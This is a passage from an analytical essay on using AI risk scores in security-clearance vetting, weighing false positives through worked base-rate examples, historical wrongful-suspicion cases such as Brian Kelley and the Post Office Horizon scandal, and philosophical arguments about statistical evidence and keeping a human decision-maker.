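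An invented case shows how the rule works with debt. Helen is a logistics planner with a Secret clearance, and her partner Mark died in January. Mark had been paying off their joint loan from his own account, which the bank froze after his death. The payments stopped in February, and by the summer the lender had recorded a default of $24,000. According to the DCSA official, unpaid debts trigger an alert when they total more than $20,000 and are more than 120 days late. DCSA's yearly check of Helen's credit report picks up the default in September.

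The analyst matches Helen's Social Security number and gets a loan statement from the lender. There is no self-report on file, but leave records show that Helen took two weeks off in January after a bereavement. When her security officer asks about the loan, Helen says that the lender's letters went to Mark's email address and that she knew nothing about the default. She calls the lender the next day and agrees to a repayment plan.

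SEAD 4 treats an inability to pay debts as a possible reason to refuse or revoke a clearance, partly because people short of money may be tempted to get it illegally. One of the conditions it lists as reducing this concern covers financial problems largely beyond a person's control, such as those caused by a death, a divorce or a medical emergency. The person must also have "acted responsibly under the circumstances". Mark's death explains why the payments stopped, but the adjudicator still has to look at what Helen did once she knew.

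Her repayment plan may count under another condition, for people who have started a good-faith effort to repay and are keeping to it. An adjudicator might give the plan less weight because Helen made it after the alert. That would be unfair if she hadn't known about the debt, so the date she found out is the most important fact to establish. If Mark alone signed for the loan, Helen could instead dispute the debt with documents.

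| Question | Evidence for closing the case | Evidence for escalating it |
|---|---|---|
| When did the payments stop? | The month after Mark died | A year before he died |
| When did Helen find out? | When her security officer asked | In March, when she signed for a letter from the lender |
| What else has changed? | Funeral costs and one income instead of two | Gambling losses that she has hidden |
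| How is she repaying? | From her salary or Mark's life insurance | With a large sum she cannot explain |
| What did she tell the investigator? | An accurate account, or a prompt correction of a mistake | A denial that she knew to be false |

Escalating the case means investigating further, and doesn't imply that Helen is a spy. The adjudicator also has options besides closing the case or revoking her clearance. Under SEAD 4, an adjudicator can recommend approval with a warning about future incidents, or with an exception if the agency can manage the specific risk. If Helen has been seeing a grief counsellor, the adjudicator isn't allowed to hold that alone against her.

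The interview needs care because the answers can themselves put a clearance at risk. Under the guidelines, someone who refuses to answer truthfully will normally lose their clearance, and someone who deliberately makes a false statement can lose it too. A grieving person who guesses at dates may appear evasive. The investigator can reduce this danger by showing Helen the loan statement and giving her time to find her papers.

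SEAD 4 also requires adjudicators to resolve "any doubt" in favour of national security. If Mark's bank takes months to release his statements, Helen could lose her clearance because she can't prove her explanation. In a 2025 case about finances, DOHA, the Pentagon's hearings and appeals office, denied a clearance under the same guidelines. Waiting for a bank statement does little harm compared with losing a clearance, provided the agency doesn't treat Helen as a suspect in the meantime.

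An adjudicator can revoke a clearance without thinking the person is likely to be a spy, because SEAD 4 also covers broader concerns about reliability and judgement. The earlier estimate put the chance of espionage for someone with debt trouble at about 1 in 2,000, even on a generous reading of the evidence. A revocation may therefore be correct under the guidelines and still be a false positive if the employer set out to find spies. The adjudicator should record which concern they upheld, so that nobody later reads a money problem as suspected espionage.

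### What a second check can achieve

In the earlier worked example, a reviewer who confirmed 90 per cent of the real insiders and cleared 95 per cent of the 2,000 flagged innocent people would still label about 100 innocent people as risks, along with 7 insiders.

The review is still useful. Its likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 5, or 18, so it improves the odds that a flagged person is an insider from 1:250 to about 1:14. For half the labels to be correct, the ratio would have to be 250, which means that a reviewer who confirmed 90 per cent of insiders could wrongly confirm only about 7 of the 2,000 innocent people.

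Even the figure of 100 assumes that the reviewer clears 95 per cent of the innocent people the software has flagged. They are harder to clear than their colleagues because the software flagged them for looking like insiders. A reviewer who only rereads the same logs will find many of these people suspicious for the same reasons. If that reviewer wrongly confirmed half of them, 1,000 innocent people would be labelled as risks alongside the 7 insiders, and only 0.7 per cent of the labels would be correct, barely better than the original alerts. A reviewer who only checked that each score was above the threshold would confirm everyone.

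A useful review therefore needs new evidence. Helen's loan statement can clear her because its dates come from the lender and do not depend on her risk score. SEAD 4 already applies this principle to the polygraph by barring an agency from acting against someone solely because an examiner reads the charts as deceptive. The same restriction would make sense for an AI system's score.

Review can also discard true alerts. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, simulated this with alerts about attacks on computer networks. Three AI-assisted detectors together flagged 98.4 per cent of attacks and 14.3 per cent of harmless events. An analyst reviewed a random share of the alerts, with the same accuracy as the reviewer above, and the system acted automatically on the rest. If r is the share reviewed, the results are:

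attacks acted on = 98.4% × (1 − 0.10 × r)

harmless events acted on = 14.3% × (1 − 0.95 × r)

| Share of alerts reviewed | Attacks acted on | Harmless events acted on |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 97.1% | 12.6% |
| 25% | 95.9% | 10.9% |
| 100% | 88.5% | 0.7% |

Full review nearly eliminated false alarms but let through more attacks. Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that reviewing some alerts is better than reviewing all or none. Review could not have improved detection in their model, because the analyst can dismiss alerts but cannot discover attacks that the software missed, and every unreviewed alert about an attack counts as a success. They acknowledge that more review would be better if automatic responses sometimes failed.

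Both results change in a straight line as r rises, so if the harm from each kind of error is fixed, the best choice is to review either all alerts or none. In the simulation, where 2 per cent of events are attacks, full review misses about 20 more attacks per 10,000 events than no review but prevents about 1,330 mistaken actions. Full review is therefore better unless a missed attack does more than about 68 times as much harm as a mistaken action. An employer with too few analysts to review every alert would do better to choose alerts by priority than at random.

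The balance is very different in vetting because insiders are rare. In the worked example, reviewing all 2,008 alerts wrongly clears about one insider and spares 1,900 innocent people. Acting on every alert without review would make sense only if missing an insider did more than about 2,400 times the harm of wrongly acting against an employee. An agency guarding nuclear weapons might accept that ratio for a suspension of a few hours, but that ratio would be much harder to defend for a dismissal.

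The simulation also keeps the analyst's accuracy fixed, so it leaves out the effect of better evidence. If the analyst recognised 98 per cent of real attacks instead of 90, full review would stop about 96 per cent of all attacks and still act on only 0.7 per cent of harmless events.

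## What a wrong label does to the employee and the employer

The rule for setting a threshold requires a value for F, the harm done by flagging an innocent person. That harm depends heavily on what the employer does after the alert. Some people never hear about the alert, while others lose an assignment, a salary or a reputation while the employer is still investigating.

### How the harm builds up

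An open alert can hold back an employee's career before anyone has accused them of anything. When contractors complained in September 2026 that unresolved alerts were keeping staff out of new posts, DCSA said that about 948,000 contractor employees were enrolled in continuous vetting. Jamison reports that the agency also had trouble contacting some of the people whose records trigger alerts. An old phone number could therefore keep a case open.

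DCSA has not said how many people are waiting for an alert to be resolved at any one time, but the number can be roughly estimated. If contractors generate alerts at the overall rate of 1.13 per 100 people a quarter, there are about 10,700 new alerts each quarter, or 117 a day. If each stayed open for 13 days, the average that the Department of Homeland Security reported for its own alerts, about 1,500 would be open at once. At 90 days, about 10,600 would be. Most of these people will not be trying to change jobs, but a slow answer can be as damaging as a wrong one for those who are.

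The employee may next lose access to classified systems, and many cleared staff cannot do their jobs without it. In one case, the Investigations and Threat Management Service (ITMS), a security unit in the US Commerce Department, investigated everyone in a small liaison office. The department moved them into conference rooms with no duties, where they watched Netflix and made "Gummy Bear art". According to a July 2021 report by the minority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, the department paid them $1,179,154 for a combined 127 months. ITMS referred three of them to the Justice Department, which declined to prosecute any.

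That is about $9,300 per person per month. If the employer in the earlier example sidelined each of its 2,000 wrongly flagged staff for one month, it would spend about $18.6 million on wages for no work, or $2.3 million for each of the 8 insiders it had flagged.

Some people lose their jobs. ITMS opened a case on a special agent in the Commerce Department's export-control bureau shortly after the agent received a medal from the Secretary. The case concerned a relationship with a Ukrainian national that an earlier background check had reviewed and cleared. The department revoked the agent's clearance and then, on a weekday evening, offered a separation agreement that expired early the next morning. The agent signed it before being able to get a lawyer. Senate staff took this account from an anonymous interview, so it lacks the department's side.

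Suspicion can also outlast the investigation. ITMS held up another official's clearance transfer over a supposed "threat of foreign influence", although its agents hinted in the last interrogation that they knew of no real link to terrorists. The official's original agency later completed a favourable review, but by then the label had blocked promotion at Commerce. A department lawyer who was never accused of wrongdoing had still not risen in pay grade nearly a decade after an ITMS investigation. Nobody can prove that the lawyer would otherwise have been promoted, and this kind of uncertainty makes redress harder to get.

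### Brian Kelley, suspected in place of Robert Hanssen

In the 1990s the FBI was looking for a Russian spy inside US intelligence and settled on Brian Kelley, an undercover CIA officer, as its suspect. Kelley had exposed a State Department official, Felix Bloch, as a suspected spy, and somebody had then warned the Russians. Kelley told CBS News' *To Catch A Spy* that only about seven people at the CIA knew of the case and that investigators had "eliminated everybody but me".

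This reasoning works by elimination, so if the culprit is not one of the seven, the last person left will be innocent. The leak had come from Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who was not among them. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) found that the FBI never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees during the search.

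Evidence in Kelley's favour made matters worse for him. He passed a polygraph, and his lawyer, John Moustakas, says that investigators took this as proof that he was a perfect spy who could beat the test. An FBI agent posing as a Russian officer then came to Kelley's door and offered him an escape route. Kelley reported the visit the next morning, and Moustakas says that the team took this as a sign of brilliance too. When investigators confronted him, they produced his hand-drawn jogging map of a local park, which they believed marked the places where he left documents.

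Passing the polygraph should have counted in Kelley's favour. In the National Research Council's figures for the sensitive threshold, 20 per cent of spies and 84 per cent of innocent people pass. An investigator who had put the chance of Kelley's guilt at 50 per cent should have lowered it to about 19 per cent after he passed. Investigators who would take either result as a sign of guilt learn nothing from the test and have no reason to give it.

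The Inspector General considered the FBI's initial decision to suspect Kelley understandable, but found that the squad became so committed to it that it lost some of its objectivity. One reason was a belief that his name had emerged from "an objective and scientific process". Senior managers had serious doubts, yet often deferred to the investigators. The FBI then sent prosecutors a 70-page report written as if there were no doubt, and did not fully inform them of the weaknesses in its proof. According to CBS News, eight of the roughly 25 investigators believed that Kelley was telling the truth.

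New evidence cleared Kelley. The FBI offered money in Moscow for information and obtained a Russian file containing a recording of the spy talking to his handler. The voice was not Kelley's. Some of the team still argued that he had used an intermediary, until somebody recognised the voice as Hanssen's.

By then the CIA had kept Kelley suspended with pay for a year and a half. Moustakas says investigators threatened him with capital charges and told his sisters, daughters, friends and colleagues that he was a Russian agent. Kelley spent the time at home expecting arrest. The FBI later exonerated him, and he went back to the CIA to teach other spy-catchers about the mistakes in the case.

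The error also hurt the FBI, because nobody was looking at Hanssen while investigators pursued Kelley. Hanssen had been inactive for years when he discovered, on the FBI's computer system, that the search was focused on a CIA officer. The Inspector General counts this discovery as one of two reasons he resumed spying. Russian intelligence paid him $50,000 in August 1999, the same month investigators confronted Kelley, and he delivered another large stack of classified documents in November 2000. David Szady, who ran the investigation, told CBS News, correctly, that the leads had pointed to the CIA and that the team did eventually catch the spy.

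### The Commerce Department and Sherry Chen

ITMS began as a protective unit for the Commerce Secretary and gradually took up criminal and counterintelligence cases. Its documents show that it searched staff email for Chinese phrases such as "funding support" and "state key laboratory". A scientist who works with Chinese colleagues could easily use those phrases every week, so a match was very weak evidence of spying. Whistleblowers also told the Senate staff that agents ran ethnic surnames through secure databases and targeted divisions with many Asian-American employees.

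Sherry Chen, an award-winning Chinese-born hydrologist, came under investigation after she allegedly downloaded unclassified information and passed it to a foreign national. ITMS agents questioned her for seven hours. Chen says they ignored evidence in her favour, told her she did not need a lawyer and dictated an incriminating statement. The agents referred the case to the FBI, and federal prosecutors charged her in 2014.

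Prosecutors later dropped every charge. Chen then challenged the department before the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals by federal employees. The judge concluded that the information she had shared was public, and noted that investigators had found no evidence that she gave anything secret or proprietary to a Chinese official. The department appealed her reinstatement, and in July 2021, about seven years after the charges, she was still on administrative leave. The government later settled with her.

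Another of the unit's cases was less clear. Chunzai Wang, an oceanographer at the same department, had contracts with Chinese talent programmes while he was a federal employee, and he was convicted of accepting a salary from China. Prosecutors dropped five other counts and asked for no punishment beyond the one night he had served. The judge said that Wang had made mistakes but called the felony charge regrettable. The investigators had found a real breach, and the harm came from treating it as much more serious than it was.

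ITMS rarely closed a case. Nearly 2,000 were open at the end of 2020, and a supervisor, Clifton Dyer, calculated that new reports had gone an average of 690 days without any investigative activity. Dyer saw no reason for 90 per cent of the cases to be open, and suspected that senior officials wanted a high number to make the unit look effective. One file concerned a child who had joined classmates in writing to the Secretary to ask for better protection for a species of whale. Agents searched for the child's name in police and homeland-security databases.

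Outside reviews of the Department of Commerce's Investigations and Threat Management Service (ITMS) did not lead to its closure until 2021. The government's counterintelligence centre examined the unit in 2011, 2013 and 2016 and praised its "excellent initiatives". The department's inspector general had received complaints since 2017. The inspector general's March 2021 investigation report led the department to commission a wider review, according to the department's *Report of the Programmatic Review of the Investigations and Threat Management Service* (2021). Department lawyers then concluded that ITMS had lacked "adequate legal authority" for the criminal investigations it had run for 15 years, and the department abolished it, according to Stars and Stripes (2021).

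The Senate staff relied on more than two dozen whistleblowers, some of whom had fallen out with the unit's director, so individual stories may be one-sided. The staff also acknowledged that many of the investigations concerned legitimate threats. But the lawyers' review, which the department itself ordered, supports the main charge that the unit acted outside its powers.

### The Horizon convictions

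Sub-postmasters run local branches of the British Post Office. From 1999 the branches used Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, which sometimes showed that money was missing when it was not. The Post Office held sub-postmasters liable for these shortfalls and accused many of them of stealing.

The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015, or roughly 60 a year. The BBC reports that more than 900 were wrongly accused. Many more people lost money without being taken to court.

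The Horizon software produced the figures, but people at the Post Office chose to believe them, and courts relied on them to convict. Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had "disastrous impact on victims"* reports that the inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, was satisfied that senior employees and some junior ones "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors. They still maintained that it was accurate.

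When hundreds of sub-postmasters blame the computer, and their branches have nothing in common except the software, a shared fault is a much better explanation than a wave of theft. Anyone who judges each file separately will miss this, because a single sub-postmaster who blames the computer may be lying. A group of sub-postmasters sued together, and in 2019 the High Court found that bugs in the software, Horizon, could create false shortfalls.

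In the first volume of its final report, the Post Office Horizon Inquiry (2025) describes harms that range from repaying a small sum to wrongful imprisonment, and notes that some people died before they received any compensation. The BBC's account of the findings adds abuse, financial ruin, divorce and alcoholism. At least 59 people contemplated suicide, and the inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, saw a "real possibility" that 13 people took their own lives because of what had happened to them.

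By the time the Post Office published *We apologise unreservedly*, its response to that volume of the inquiry's final report, 9,100 people had received more than £1.2 billion in compensation. The average was about £130,000 each, though their losses varied widely. The remaining volumes could not appear before September 2026, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*, and the police were waiting for them before recommending any charges.

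### How far these cases bear on AI

None of the three cases involved modern AI, and people made or approved every accusation. Horizon was ordinary accounting software, ITMS used keyword searches and kept cases in a spreadsheet, and FBI investigators chose Kelley. The cases therefore cannot be used to estimate how often an AI system would accuse an innocent person, or to show that it would do worse than these investigators. They are also known because the errors were discovered, so they provide little evidence of how common wrong labels are.

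These cases are more useful as evidence of how people treat a result that looks objective. The FBI squad trusted its suspect partly because it thought a scientific process had identified him, and Post Office staff trusted Horizon's totals over the people who worked with them. People could easily trust an AI risk score in the same way. Horizon also shows that faulty software can generate the same false evidence in every office that uses it, so the harm can spread beyond the people on any one biased investigator's list.

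Kelley's case also partly supports more automated monitoring. While Kelley was under suspicion, Hanssen was searching the FBI's case system for his own name, his home address and the places where he left documents. The system could record such searches, but the FBI seldom reviewed the records without a specific allegation. The Inspector General concluded that an audit would have identified Hanssen as someone worth investigating. A written rule that flagged anyone who repeatedly searched espionage files for their own name or address would not have needed AI and would have flagged few innocent people.

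ITMS read an ordinary scientific contact of Chen's as espionage, and that kind of mistake could recur on a larger scale. The Pentagon plans to use software to look for foreign ties among the academics it funds, after its inspector general found that two overseers were too few to vet 27,000 research awards. *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (Sternstein, 2026) reports that some academics fear a repeat of the China Initiative, under which the first Trump administration charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and then dropped nearly all the charges. If the software wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the awards, each of two overseers would have 270 false alarms to resolve. David Cattler, who led DCSA until September 2025, said that such tools were "extremely useful" for finding patterns in large datasets, but should help human analysts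 to "assess context and intent".

### When staff stop asking for help

Wrong labels can also weaken security by teaching staff to keep quiet about their mistakes. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (Gelman, Hastings and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 sources, attributes the largest share of insider threats to people who mean no harm, and 80 per cent of those people's harmful actions to human error. When someone sends a file to the wrong person, the employer often finds out soonest if the sender admits it.

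One of the ITMS cases began with this kind of honesty. A foreign-born military veteran who was moving from the State Department to Commerce reported being harassed online by conspiratorial groups. ITMS then investigated the veteran, and the clearance transfer took two years longer than it should have. Officials eventually decided that the unit's allegations had no merit. A colleague who heard about the case might reasonably conclude that it was safer not to report harassment.

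Kelley was similarly penalised for reporting the fake Russian at his door. But when Hanssen grew nervous after breaking into colleagues' computers, he told his managers he had done it to reveal a security flaw, and they believed him. A report is evidence in someone's favour, but an analyst still has to check whether it is true.

Fear of losing a clearance can also keep people away from doctors. *Mental health not costing many troops security clearances, data shows* (Winkie, 2023) describes Pentagon data indicating that troops seldom lose or fail to get a clearance over psychological issues, and far less often than for other reasons. Yet the fear persists among troops despite years of assurances from military leaders.

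The data should reassure most people, but they do not make it irrational to fear that seeking treatment could end a career. They cover only final decisions, not the months of questions or the missed posting that may come before a favourable one. They also cover only people whose condition came to light, so they omit those who avoided treatment to protect their careers. Even a small chance of losing a career may deter someone whose symptoms seem bearable. An agency that wants staff to seek help could publish how long these cases take and what happens to people's work in the meantime, as well as how the cases end.

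The direct loss to security from this silence is probably small. In the earlier example, about 15,000 of an employer's 100,000 staff were in some kind of personal crisis, including three insiders. If fear led one in ten of them to hide the problem, about 1,500 people would go without support, and the expected number of insiders among them would be 0.3. Nearly all the harm would fall on innocent staff. The employer would lose more if the same people also stopped reporting accidents and suspicious approaches by strangers.

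Employees may also come to resent their employer. Gelman and colleagues find that employees often see monitoring as a sign that their employer distrusts them. In Nuremberg, Germany, managers at the clothing chain H&M kept records of employees' health, time off and family problems. A mistake on a network drive exposed the records, and a German data-protection authority fined the company €35.3 million. An insider-risk programme that records divorces and illnesses holds the same kind of information, even if its purpose is more serious.

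A literature review can collect complaints and court cases, but only a comparison of similar workplaces with and without monitoring could show whether monitoring makes staff less loyal. Gelman and colleagues accept monitoring but want it to be focused, partly because too many alerts can hide the real signs. They also cite a figure that 15 per cent of departing employees took sensitive intellectual property with them. The figure comes from DTEX, which sells monitoring software and so has an interest in a high number, but even a much lower one would justify watching what people copy in their last weeks and give employers a selfish reason not to drive innocent people out.

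### Robert Hanssen and the cost of a missed insider

Hanssen's case is also the best argument against being too cautious about false positives. He spied on and off from 1979 to 2001, and the information he sold contributed to the execution of at least three people. The Inspector General estimated that his second period of spying alone did hundreds of millions of dollars of damage to intelligence programmes.

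The FBI reinvestigated Hanssen's background only once in 25 years, and the investigators could not see his personnel file or credit reports and did not interview him. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer. The supervisor dismissed the concern. Years later FBI specialists caught Hanssen trying to install password-breaking software. He said he had needed it to connect a colour printer, and the FBI did not record the incident in his file.

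After the CIA spy Aldrich Ames was arrested in 1994, managers in the FBI's national-security division asked for random polygraph tests. The bureau's most senior officials refused, largely because they worried about innocent people failing. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, never took a polygraph during his career.

The prospect of a polygraph might have deterred Hanssen, even if the test itself might not have caught him. He told investigators that if he had thought the risk of detection was very great, "I would never have done it". When they asked which measure would have deterred him most, he named a detailed financial disclosure form. He had been depositing Russian cash in a savings account in his own name at a bank a block from FBI headquarters.

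Financial disclosure and computer audits, unlike a polygraph, rest on facts that an analyst can check, but the FBI made little use of either. It therefore had more options than the two its leaders seem to have debated, testing everyone or trusting everyone.

Watching for personal trouble would have had mixed results. Colleagues saw a man with six children who went to mass every day and had no drink, drug or gambling problem. But by 1999 he had serious debts, which were the other reason he went back to spying. A credit check then could have given an analyst a reason to look, though by that time he had already been a spy for 20 years.

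Dollar costs give a rough comparison of the two kinds of error. Suppose a spy like Hanssen costs $300 million, and a false flag costs only the wages of someone who is not working, which come to $9,300 for one month or $167,000 for Kelley's year and a half. The table shows how many times more a missed spy would cost.

| | One month idle | Eighteen months idle |
|---|---|---|
| Every missed spy is like Hanssen | 32,000 | 1,800 |
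| One missed spy in 50 is, and the rest do no damage | 650 | 36 |

In the earlier polygraph example, the most sensitive threshold was the best choice when a miss did more than about 420 times the harm of a false flag. Many spies are minor figures, so the second row is probably more realistic. In that row, the sensitive threshold is right if a false flag takes a month to resolve, and the strict one is right if it takes eighteen, so an employer that resolves cases quickly can justify investigating more people. If every spy did as much damage as Hanssen, the most sensitive threshold would be justified however badly the employer treated the people it flagged.

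Counting only wages leaves out the executions on one side and the ruined families on the other. Including any sensible value for Kelley's ordeal would lower the figures in the second column, while shorter and more discreet checks would move an employer towards the first column.

Slow resolution can also leave real risks in place. In September 2026 the Homeland Security Department's inspector general reported that dozens of US immigration service employees had stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns (Newhouse, 2026, *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns*). The department replied that it was "simply incorrect" to suggest they had held national-security posts for years without appropriate vetting. Some or all of these employees may be harmless, but until someone finishes checking, the innocent ones remain under suspicion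 and any who pose a real threat keep their access.

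## The arguments for a human final decision, and against it

An employer that uses AI to check its staff must decide who or what may turn an alert into a label. Officials often promise to keep "a human in the loop", which means only that a person takes part somewhere in an automated process. At least four arrangements fit that promise, and a good argument for one may only weakly support another.

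### Four ways to divide the work

| Arrangement | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-off | Recommends a label, or recommends closing the alert | Accepts or rejects the recommendation |
| Fresh decision | Raises the alert and collects records | Investigates and reaches a verdict before seeing the software's |
| Appeal only | Labels the employee | Reconsiders the label if the employee objects |
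| Clear-only | Closes alerts that look harmless, but can never confirm one | Decides all the others |

Nevada has planned a sign-off system for unemployment benefits, in which AI would read the hearing transcript and documents and draft a ruling for a human referee to sign or revise. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), the state hoped to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. DCSA's plans sound similar. Mark Nehmer told Defense One that the AI's package of evidence should let a senior analyst say "this is exactly the conclusion I will come to". The eAdjudication software is a clear-only system for applicants. It grants simple clearances and passes the rest to an adjudicator.

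The arrangements require very different amounts of staff time. In the worked example with 100,000 staff, the system produced 2,008 alerts, 8 of them about real insiders. At Nevada's speeds, signing off every alert would take about 170 hours, while deciding each one afresh would take about 6,000 hours, or more than three analysts for a year. If clear-only software correctly closed 80 per cent of the false alerts but wrongly closed one in ten of the real ones, people would still have about 400 innocent employees and 7 insiders to investigate, which would take one analyst about eight months. An error by clear-only software can hide an insider, but it cannot by itself label an innocent employee as one.

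### The case for a human decision

Officials who run vetting programmes mostly favour a human decision, at least in public. David Cattler, the former DCSA director, told C4ISRNET that human and computer review together are "incredibly powerful". While still in office, he said that each of the agency's cases represents "an American entitled to a fair shake", ClearanceJobs reported. In 2019 Terry Carpenter, who was in charge of the Pentagon's new vetting computer system, promised that "no decision will be made by a machine", according to Defense One's *AI Is Already Keeping Tabs on 1 Million Clearance Holders*. MeriTalk reported a weaker promise from James Shappell of DCSA's insider-threat centre to "not lose the human in the loop", which any of the four arrangements would satisfy.

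INSA advises companies to treat AI output as "decision support, not definitive judgments", and wants human analysts to interpret the context and choose what to do. The only source it cites for this advice is a software vendor's blog post. Statements like these are good evidence of what practitioners believe, or think the public wants to hear, but weak evidence that people make better decisions.

The officials rarely spell out their reasoning. A fuller version of the argument would be:

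1. Wrongly labelling someone a security risk does that person serious harm.
2. Whether an unusual event is a sign of risk usually depends on facts that are missing from the data, and someone has to go and find them.
3. A statistic about people who resemble an employee does not show what that employee has done.
4. An employer that judges someone this gravely owes that person reasons, from somebody who can answer for them.
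5. A flaw in one model can affect everyone the model assesses.
6. A person can find the missing facts, judge the individual, answer for the reasons and catch the model's flaws, and software on its own cannot.

Therefore a person should decide before an employer labels anyone.

Critics mostly question whether people are better than software at the tasks in the last premise. They seldom dispute that a wrong label is harmful.

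### Finding the missing context

The credit report of Helen, the bereaved planner in the earlier example, did not show why her loan had gone unpaid. A person had to ask her and then check her answer against the lender's statement.

A House committee used AI to help find American military money behind papers with Chinese partners, and its report contained errors. It named a state-backed laboratory in Wuhan as the sponsor of nine papers, but the laboratory had supported only one of them, which had no American authors or federal funding. The report also listed a paper on transistors as a Pentagon project because the paper referred to work that the US military had funded. C4ISRNET learned of these mistakes from university representatives, who knew what the records meant. Jeffrey Stoff, a former intelligence analyst, told the outlet that software should do routine work, such as comparing the funders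 a scientist discloses with a blacklist, but that people still have to inspect the results because some suspicious ties never appear in a form a machine can read.

People published the committee's report, so human approval did not prevent either mistake. The argument from context therefore supports a fresh decision, in which someone looks for new facts, but gives little support to a sign-off in which the reviewer reads only what the software has read. An appeal also lets the employee supply the context, but by then they may have lost a job because of the label. Clear-only software fits the argument reasonably well, though missing facts can also make a dangerous case look harmless.

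Better models weaken this argument more than the others. An AI agent could write to Helen's lender, request the statement and send her a list of questions. DCSA's staff already ask some people for explanations electronically. A grieving employee might say more to a sympathetic investigator than to a web form, or might prefer the form because no colleague would be watching. An employer could try both and compare how often each produced an explanation that the records confirmed.

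### Evidence about a group and evidence about a person

*Statistical evidence and individual litigants* describes a version of a well-known puzzle in the philosophy of law. The organisers of a football match sell only 100 tickets, but 1,000 spectators watch it. The organisers sue one spectator, Hatter, with no evidence against him except these numbers. There is a 90 per cent chance that he got in without paying, yet it seems wrong to hold him liable. *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification* traces the puzzle to a 1977 book by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, and asks why courts accept fallible eyewitnesses but resist statistics that are more likely to be right.

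Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, offers a causal explanation. A taxi forces Mrs. Smith off the road at night, and she cannot see its colour. Red Cab runs six of the town's ten taxis, so there is a 60 per cent chance that the taxi was Red Cab's. That is enough for a civil case, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than false. But the size of Red Cab's fleet has no causal link to the accident. If a witness reported seeing a red taxi, the taxi's colour would explain the report. Thomson calls such testimony individualized evidence. It can be less reliable than a statistic, but a jury that relies on the fleet numbers alone can be right only by luck. Thomson sympathises with people who think that makes the verdict unjust.

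The same distinction applies to an alert. If an engineer copies 3,000 files, the copying causes the log entries, which are individualized evidence that somebody used the engineer's account to copy the files. A score that depends on the engineer's age, job and foreign relatives would be the same whether or not anyone had copied anything.

However, Thomson's distinction excludes less than opponents of risk scores might hope. If Red Cab's drivers had got drunk at a company party that evening, the party would count as individualized evidence, because it could explain why a red taxi was swerving. Similarly, an employee's debt could count because it could lead the employee to sell secrets, but it would be weak evidence, since the earlier estimate put the chance that an employee with debt trouble is a spy at no more than about 1 in 2,000. Statistics can also count. In Thomson's example, a large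 difference between the racial mix of an employer's workforce and that of the local population may be evidence that the employer intends to discriminate.

The puzzle rarely arises in current vetting because the probabilities are much lower. Hatter is 90 per cent likely to be guilty, but the employee behind an alert in the worked example is only 0.4 per cent likely to be an insider, so a label would clearly be unjustified. The argument becomes important only when a model is accurate enough to make the label probably true. Thomson also considers a case in which two men shoot 100 pellets at a victim, Tice fires 95 of them, and a single pellet kills the victim. She is uncomfortable about convicting Tice of murder, even though he is 95 per cent likely to have fired the fatal pellet.

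Philosophers still disagree about whether such verdicts are always wrong, and about what makes them wrong. Ross's *Recent Work on the Proof Paradox* surveys several theories. On Martin Smith's theory, evidence justifies a belief only if the belief turning out to be false would require a special explanation. A reviewer can use this as a practical test. If a flagged employee turns out to be innocent, no special explanation is needed, because the system flags 250 innocent people for every insider. If two colleagues saw the employee hand a drive full of designs to a competitor, the employee's innocence would require one.

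Ross (2021), in *Justice in epistemic gaps*, argues that courts should sometimes rely on statistics alone. When one member of a group has certainly harmed someone, and no evidence could show which one, refusing to act can be a serious injustice to the victim. The nearest equivalent in vetting is a known leak with a few possible sources. But the FBI had such a case when it settled on Brian Kelley, and the real spy was not on its list. Routine vetting usually has no known leak, and therefore no victim with a claim.

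An agency could also reply that a clearance decision is mostly about whether to trust someone in future, while Thomson's examples concern blame for a past act. This reply is fair when the agency refuses access and says no more. It is less convincing when the agency records the person as an insider threat, because others will read that as a statement about what the person has done.

Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, gives a different account of what is wrong with judging people by statistics. Jorgensen argues that the state is unfair when it imposes extra costs on some people because others like them broke the law. On this account, the state may use predictions only if people can find out which facts count against them and can choose to avoid those facts. Jorgensen writes about policing and courts, but the conditions are easy to apply to vetting, where an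 employee can avoid unreported foreign travel but not a parent's death abroad.

Many prediction tools would fail this test. A parole tool that Chicago adopted in 1933 already used marital status as a factor. *Beyond Algorithmic Equality* (Dancy, 2026) lists financial stress and having suffered domestic violence among the variables that can raise an offender's score today. The Pentagon would not meet Jorgensen's other condition, that people know which factors count. It told C4ISRNET that it does not normally disclose the criteria or weights behind its threat assessments, "whether by manual or automated process".

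As that answer shows, human assessors can break Jorgensen's rules just as software can. The argument from individual evidence therefore restricts what an employer may base a label on, but has little bearing on who should decide. An adjudicator who signs off a label because of a high score violates the restriction, while software that confirms a label only when there is direct evidence of wrongdoing complies with it. The argument favours a fresh decision over a sign-off only if the person deciding looks for such evidence.

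### Reasons from someone who can answer for them

An employee about to lose a career can reasonably want to know why, and to argue with whoever made the decision. But under Nevada's plan, a referee could sign a draft ruling without having worked through the case. The department will investigate if the referee disagrees with the draft, according to AUSPUBLAW. Agreeing apparently prompts no investigation, so it is also easier.

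Carpenter answered in 2019 that staff would have a complete list of how the algorithm reached its recommendation, and could click on any piece of data to see it. That would help them find errors, but somebody would still have to explain to Helen why a default that began after her partner's death should count against her, or admit that the judgement was wrong.

Huq (2020) concludes in *A Right to a Human Decision* that people's interest in taking part in a decision and hearing reasons for it does not justify a general right to a human decision-maker. Current language models can write clear reasons and respond to objections, and the reasons people give are not always good. The investigators who suspected Kelley, for example, had reasons for all their conclusions, including that passing a polygraph made him look guiltier.

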